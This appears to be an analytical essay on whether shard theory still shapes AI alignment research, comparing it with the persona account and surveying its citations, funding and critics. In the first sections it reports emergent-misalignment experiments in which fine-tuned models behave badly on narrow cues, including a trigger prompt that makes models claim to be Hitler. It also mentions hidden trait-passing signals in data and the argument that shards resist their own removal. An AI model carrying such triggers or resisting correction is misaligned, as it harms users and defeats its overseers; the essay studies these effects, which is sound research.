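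The misbehaviour in these models goes well beyond bad code and poisoned fish, but its triggers are narrow. Shard theory can explain this combination if a shard's aim can be a general concept while its activation still depends on context. It also partly fits the original experiment, where Betley and colleagues noticed that their model misbehaved more when the questions looked like coding tasks. Still, a model trained only on insecure code misbehaves without any cue. The harmless examples in the mixtures presumably taught the models when to behave, and shards aren't needed to explain that. *Conditional misalignment* interprets its results as "conditional personas", so the persona account can accommodate them too.

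Some of the triggers are difficult to explain by character alone. One set of training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. During training, a prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After training, most of the models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that prompt and almost never did without it. But the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made some of the models claim to be Hitler. A reader who inferred the Assistant's character from that instruction would expect the opposite. The shared wording seems to have activated the tendency regardless of the instruction's meaning, which is closer to a shard with a crude trigger than to a choice of character.

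The same experiment is less encouraging for shard theorists' hope of reliably shaping an AI's values by planning its training, because the same plan produced models with very different dispositions. The researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, and excluded one in which the prompt had failed to suppress the Hitler persona. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the remaining models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A different training prompt gave much cleaner results.

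Emergent misalignment therefore rules out only a version of shard theory in which influences stay close to the tasks that produced them. To do better, shard theorists would have to predict which concept a given training set will strengthen and which cues will activate it. They could test these predictions on mixtures like those in *Conditional misalignment*. The persona account needs a similar test. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most methods for studying personas describe behaviour without gathering evidence that could distinguish between rival explanations of a model's motives.

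### Descent or resemblance?

None of these accounts uses shard theory to explain its results. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers who, beginning in 2022, described language models as simulators of characters. Those writers include Byrnes, for something he wrote in 2024, but not Pope or Turner. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* doesn't mention shards, even where it describes kludges. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues took a steering technique from Team Shard, citing a 2024 paper by "Turner et al." that is evidently a later version of the activation addition paper.

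There are also personal connections. Alex Cloud, Turner's co-mentor, commented on a draft of *The persona selection model*. In the comments on the post, a reader quoted a long passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. The passage describes training that gradually distorts a helpful persona as means become ends in themselves, and it cites a post by Turner on how this might happen. These connections show that the people involved read one another, but they don't make the persona account a descendant of shard theory. The resemblance more likely comes from studying the same systems.

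For chatbots, the persona account now does much of what shard theory set out to do. It starts from what a language model has already learned, gives researchers something to measure, and suggests remedies. For example, Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They cite a study in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in pre-training led to a better-behaved assistant. Shard theory never produced a comparable recommendation for language models. A participant in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* suggested connecting the theory to personas as a next step, but persona research has progressed without that connection.

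The persona account can't replace shard theory for agents that never learned to imitate people. Marks and colleagues point out that a network trained from scratch to play chess or Go has no characters to select from, so its goal-directed behaviour must come from reinforcement. The same is true of the network that controlled the mouse in Team Shard's mazes.

Language models may also move in that direction. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. They hadn't noticed the persona account getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but find it plausible that it will. The reader who quoted *AI 2027* thought heavy training would keep changing the Assistant until it was no longer much like any character in the original text. Knowing which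 character the model started from would then explain less, and researchers would need an account of how reward had shaped the model since.

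## How do researchers use the word "shard" today?

Writers use "shard" to mean different things. In the 2022 essays, most shards fall well short of being agents. LessWrong's index page for Pope and colleagues' theory also describes "quite intelligent constituent shards" that might negotiate with one another, and suggests that these negotiations could explain akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. At MATS, "shard" is part of a group's name, whatever the group is studying.

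How often the word appears is therefore a poor measure of the theory's health. Surveys of the field, the dates of posts and the context in which the word is used are better evidence.

### Shard theory in the yearly surveys

Since 2023, a yearly survey has listed the main lines of work in technical AI safety. Its first edition gave shard theory its own entry, under a heading about what agents are. The entry named only Pope and Turner and estimated that the equivalent of four people worked on it full-time. But the output it praised was already experimental work on controlling and interpreting models.

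*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) renamed the entry "(Descendents of) shard theory" and described it as "now more of an empirical ML agenda". It named six people: Turner, Pope, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Evzen Wybitul and Joseph Miller. The three outputs it listed for the year were an essay on whether AIs might seek power for its own sake, the work on gradient routing, and Bose's student essay on whether the theory is true of humans. Bose's essay, the only output with "shard theory" in its title, was partly an argument against the theory, and the review also listed Bose among the critics.

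The same entry reports more than $581,458 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, some of it through MATS. The group was mostly running experiments by then, so probably little of this money paid for work on the theory itself.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has no entry for shard theory among its theoretical agendas. The theory appears instead as a cross-reference under "Character training and persona steering", in a list of related topics. Work by Turner, Cloud and their trainees is spread across other headings:

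| Work | Where the 2025 survey lists it |
|---|---|
| Gradient routing and distillation for unlearning | Removing capabilities from models |
| Azarbal's project on changing a model's context during training | Inoculation prompting |
| Turner's essay on how text about misaligned AI could make AIs misaligned | "Hyperstition studies", about stories that become training data |
| Cloud's work on models that pass on traits through hidden signals in data | Emergent misalignment |
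| Turner's work on steering Gemini | Google DeepMind |

The entry could be missing partly because the survey was reorganised, since the old heading about understanding agents has gone too. The survey's compilers also say that they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. But they include very small agendas. Byrnes's work on brain-like AI still has an entry, with an estimated one to five people. So does "tiling agents", the study of whether an AI that modifies itself will keep its goals, for which the survey lists only one researcher. Shard theory therefore didn't need many people to stay in the survey, and the compilers probably left it out because they saw too little current work on it.

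A different entry, "Human inductive biases", describes work with much the same aim as Pope had in 2022. The researchers are looking for a theory of learning that applies to both people and AI systems, in the hope that AI can learn trust and honesty as people do. Arb Research estimates that four people work on this, the same number the 2023 edition gave for shard theory. The entry doesn't mention Pope, Turner or shards.

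### When the posts stopped

By September 2025, the LessWrong index of writing on the theory that Pope and colleagues began contained 45 posts. Apart from an essay on evolution that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, all of them date from 2022 or 2023:

| Period | Posts |
|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | 24 |
| January to June 2023 | 19 |
| July to December 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 onwards | 0 |

The one post from late 2023 announced the paper on the maze-solving mouse and received no comments.

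These numbers don't prove that everyone stopped posting. LessWrong's users choose which posts to index, and they miss some, including Bose's 2024 essay, which has "shard theory" in its title. Turner also moved his writing to his own website. Still, if the subject had kept an active following on LessWrong, somebody would probably have kept the index up to date.

Readers' scores for the posts also suggest that the experiments attracted more interest than most of the theory. The post on steering GPT-2-XL scored highest, with 414 points. *Reward is not the optimization target* had 355, the first post on the maze study 312, and the central essay 235. An April Fools' post in which Turner announced "definitive confirmation" of shard theory had 166, and Chan's nine theses had 138.

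### Ten recent uses

People still discuss the theory's claims. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on LessWrong, Larsen summarises the theory's account of how values survive reflection. He uses paperclips as his example, but the argument is the one Turner made about diamonds, that a shard has reason to resist its own removal.

Larsen then restates the argument for goals in general, without shards. As a counterexample, he mentions philosophically inclined teenagers who go through a nihilist phase. He adds that the phase soon ends. The example therefore seems fairly weak to me, since the earlier values apparently come back.

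The table sorts this and nine other uses of "shard", "shard theory" or "reward is not the optimization target". They come from following the theory's authors, critics and successors rather than from a systematic search, so this is not a complete list. Most date from 2025 or 2026, but Larsen's note and the forum discussion may be slightly older.

| Use | What the writer does with the theory | Kind of use |
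|---|---|---|
| Turner's essay on reward hacking in 2025 | Defends and narrows his forecast about reward | Relies on or tests a specific claim |
| Turner's comment on training with honest examples | Counts the result as support for his account of reinforcement | Relies on or tests a specific claim |
| An outsider's definition of a shard in terms of a network's weights | Tries to make shards measurable | Relies on or tests a specific claim |
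| Larsen | Restates the argument that shards protect themselves and offers a counterexample | Relies on or tests a specific claim |
| The forum discussion of chain-of-thought agents | Asks how well the nine theses fit newer models | Relies on or tests a specific claim |
| Oliver Daniels's comment on the honest-examples experiment | Credits the theory with emphasising messy heuristics and the path of training | Assesses a past contribution |
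| Another comment on the same experiment | Credits it with explaining policy-gradient methods to safety researchers | Assesses a past contribution |
| MATS | Calls a group's programme the "shard theory stream" | Mainly uses the name |
| Turner and Cloud's call for applicants | Recruits for experimental work under the name Team Shard | Mainly uses the name |
| Arb Research | Lists the theory as a topic related to personas | Mainly uses the name |

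Half of these uses engage with something specific to the theory, but the proportion across the whole field is almost certainly lower. Anyone who traces shard theory's influence will mostly find people who still care about it, and Turner wrote two of the five himself.

None of the ten is a research paper. Papers on closely related questions, including the persona research and Africa and Ting's study of models that grade themselves, explain their results without using the idea of shards. People still seem to discuss the theory mostly in essays and comment threads, where they can examine an idea without basing an experiment on it.

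The ten uses also give little sign that "shard" has become an ordinary working term. If it had spread widely, researchers with no interest in defending or criticising the theory would casually call a model's tendencies shards, but none of the ten uses is like this. This is only weak evidence, because a search aimed at casual uses might find some.

### True claims that were not new

In a retrospective review, Jan Kulveit, who studies how agents can consist of other agents, judged that most of shard theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true claims were original. He thought most of the theory had already appeared elsewhere, mainly in work on predictive processing and active inference or in models of the mind as many agents.

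Predictive processing holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals and learns from its errors. This is close to the self-supervised learning that Pope and Turner assumed. Active inference adds that an agent also acts to make its predictions come true. Someone who expects to be warm, for example, might put on a coat. Kulveit didn't name particular works, but Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which Ngo had mentioned, is a well-known multi-agent model. Shards that bid for plans fit the same broad category.

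Active inference and shard theory overlap, but not completely. Active inference usually explains behaviour through expectations, without a separate reward signal, whereas shard theory's central claim is about what reward builds. Kulveit might reply that the claims about reward were among shard theory's weaker parts. He thought the theory's new claims were mostly confused, citing its "naive RL intuitions" (RL is reinforcement learning) and the claim that genes can't reach human values. Turner himself has since become less confident about the claim about genes.

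*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists Kulveit first among the people working on formal models of agents within agents. He therefore had some stake in whether readers looked to shard theory or to earlier work in his area, but he was also well placed to notice where the theory repeated that work.

He also complained that the new terms didn't match those in existing research, which made it harder for alignment researchers to find that research and for people from other fields to contribute. He suspected that LessWrong's incentives made this worse, since a writer could get more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to someone else's paper.

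He also credited shard theory with bringing these ideas to many more people in alignment, through catchy names, a series of posts and ordinary conversation. Its success had led some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values, which he considered an important problem. He concluded that shards had become so popular that people probably needed to know the basics to follow what others were saying.

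That advice is now out of date for much of the field. A newcomer could read everything Arb Research lists about model psychology in 2025 and need shard theory only to understand one cross-reference. The advice still holds for anyone reading LessWrong debates from 2022 and 2023, or Turner's later essays.

Ngo went further than Kulveit, saying that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", only a restatement of the view that networks are sets of heuristics. Turner replied that shards, unlike shallow rules, build on one another until they amount to intelligence. Another reader agreed with much of Ngo's criticism but still thought shard theory improved on both the bag-of-heuristics and rational-maximiser models.

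If Turner is right, training on reward should sometimes produce networks that plan, even without a built-in planner. A network made only of shallow rules should not plan. Some researchers have investigated this question without mentioning shards. Arb Research lists a paper by Thomas Bush and colleagues, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, under both reinforcement-learning safety and reverse engineering.

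If Kulveit and Ngo are right that other researchers already held the theory's sound claims, work on those claims could continue under other names. The declining use of the word "shard" is therefore better evidence about the shard theory movement than about whether the theory's claims are true.

### Team Shard's name

Team Shard has kept its name while working mostly on steering, training and unlearning. In its description at MATS, the group invites applicants to formalise shard theory but doesn't ask for any knowledge of shards. It looks for a background in machine learning or a related quantitative field, strong programming skills and the ability to write a paper. The mentors will supervise any "conceptually motivated empirical ML research" that promotes safety, and they discuss project ideas with each trainee.

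Turner's biography on the same page places the theory among things he did "in the past", separately from his current work.

A group may keep a familiar name because applicants recognise it, former members feel attached to it, or changing it takes effort. These reasons apply whether or not anyone in the group still works on shard theory. Suppose, for illustration, that such a group would keep its name 90% of the time if it were still developing the theory and 80% of the time if it had stopped. Someone who thought continued work was 50% likely, and then learned only that the group had kept its name, should raise that probability to about 53%.

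Team Shard's recent projects are much better evidence of whether it is still developing the theory. A group developing it would be far more likely than other groups to write papers about how shards form or combine, and Team Shard's best-known projects since the maze study are about other things.
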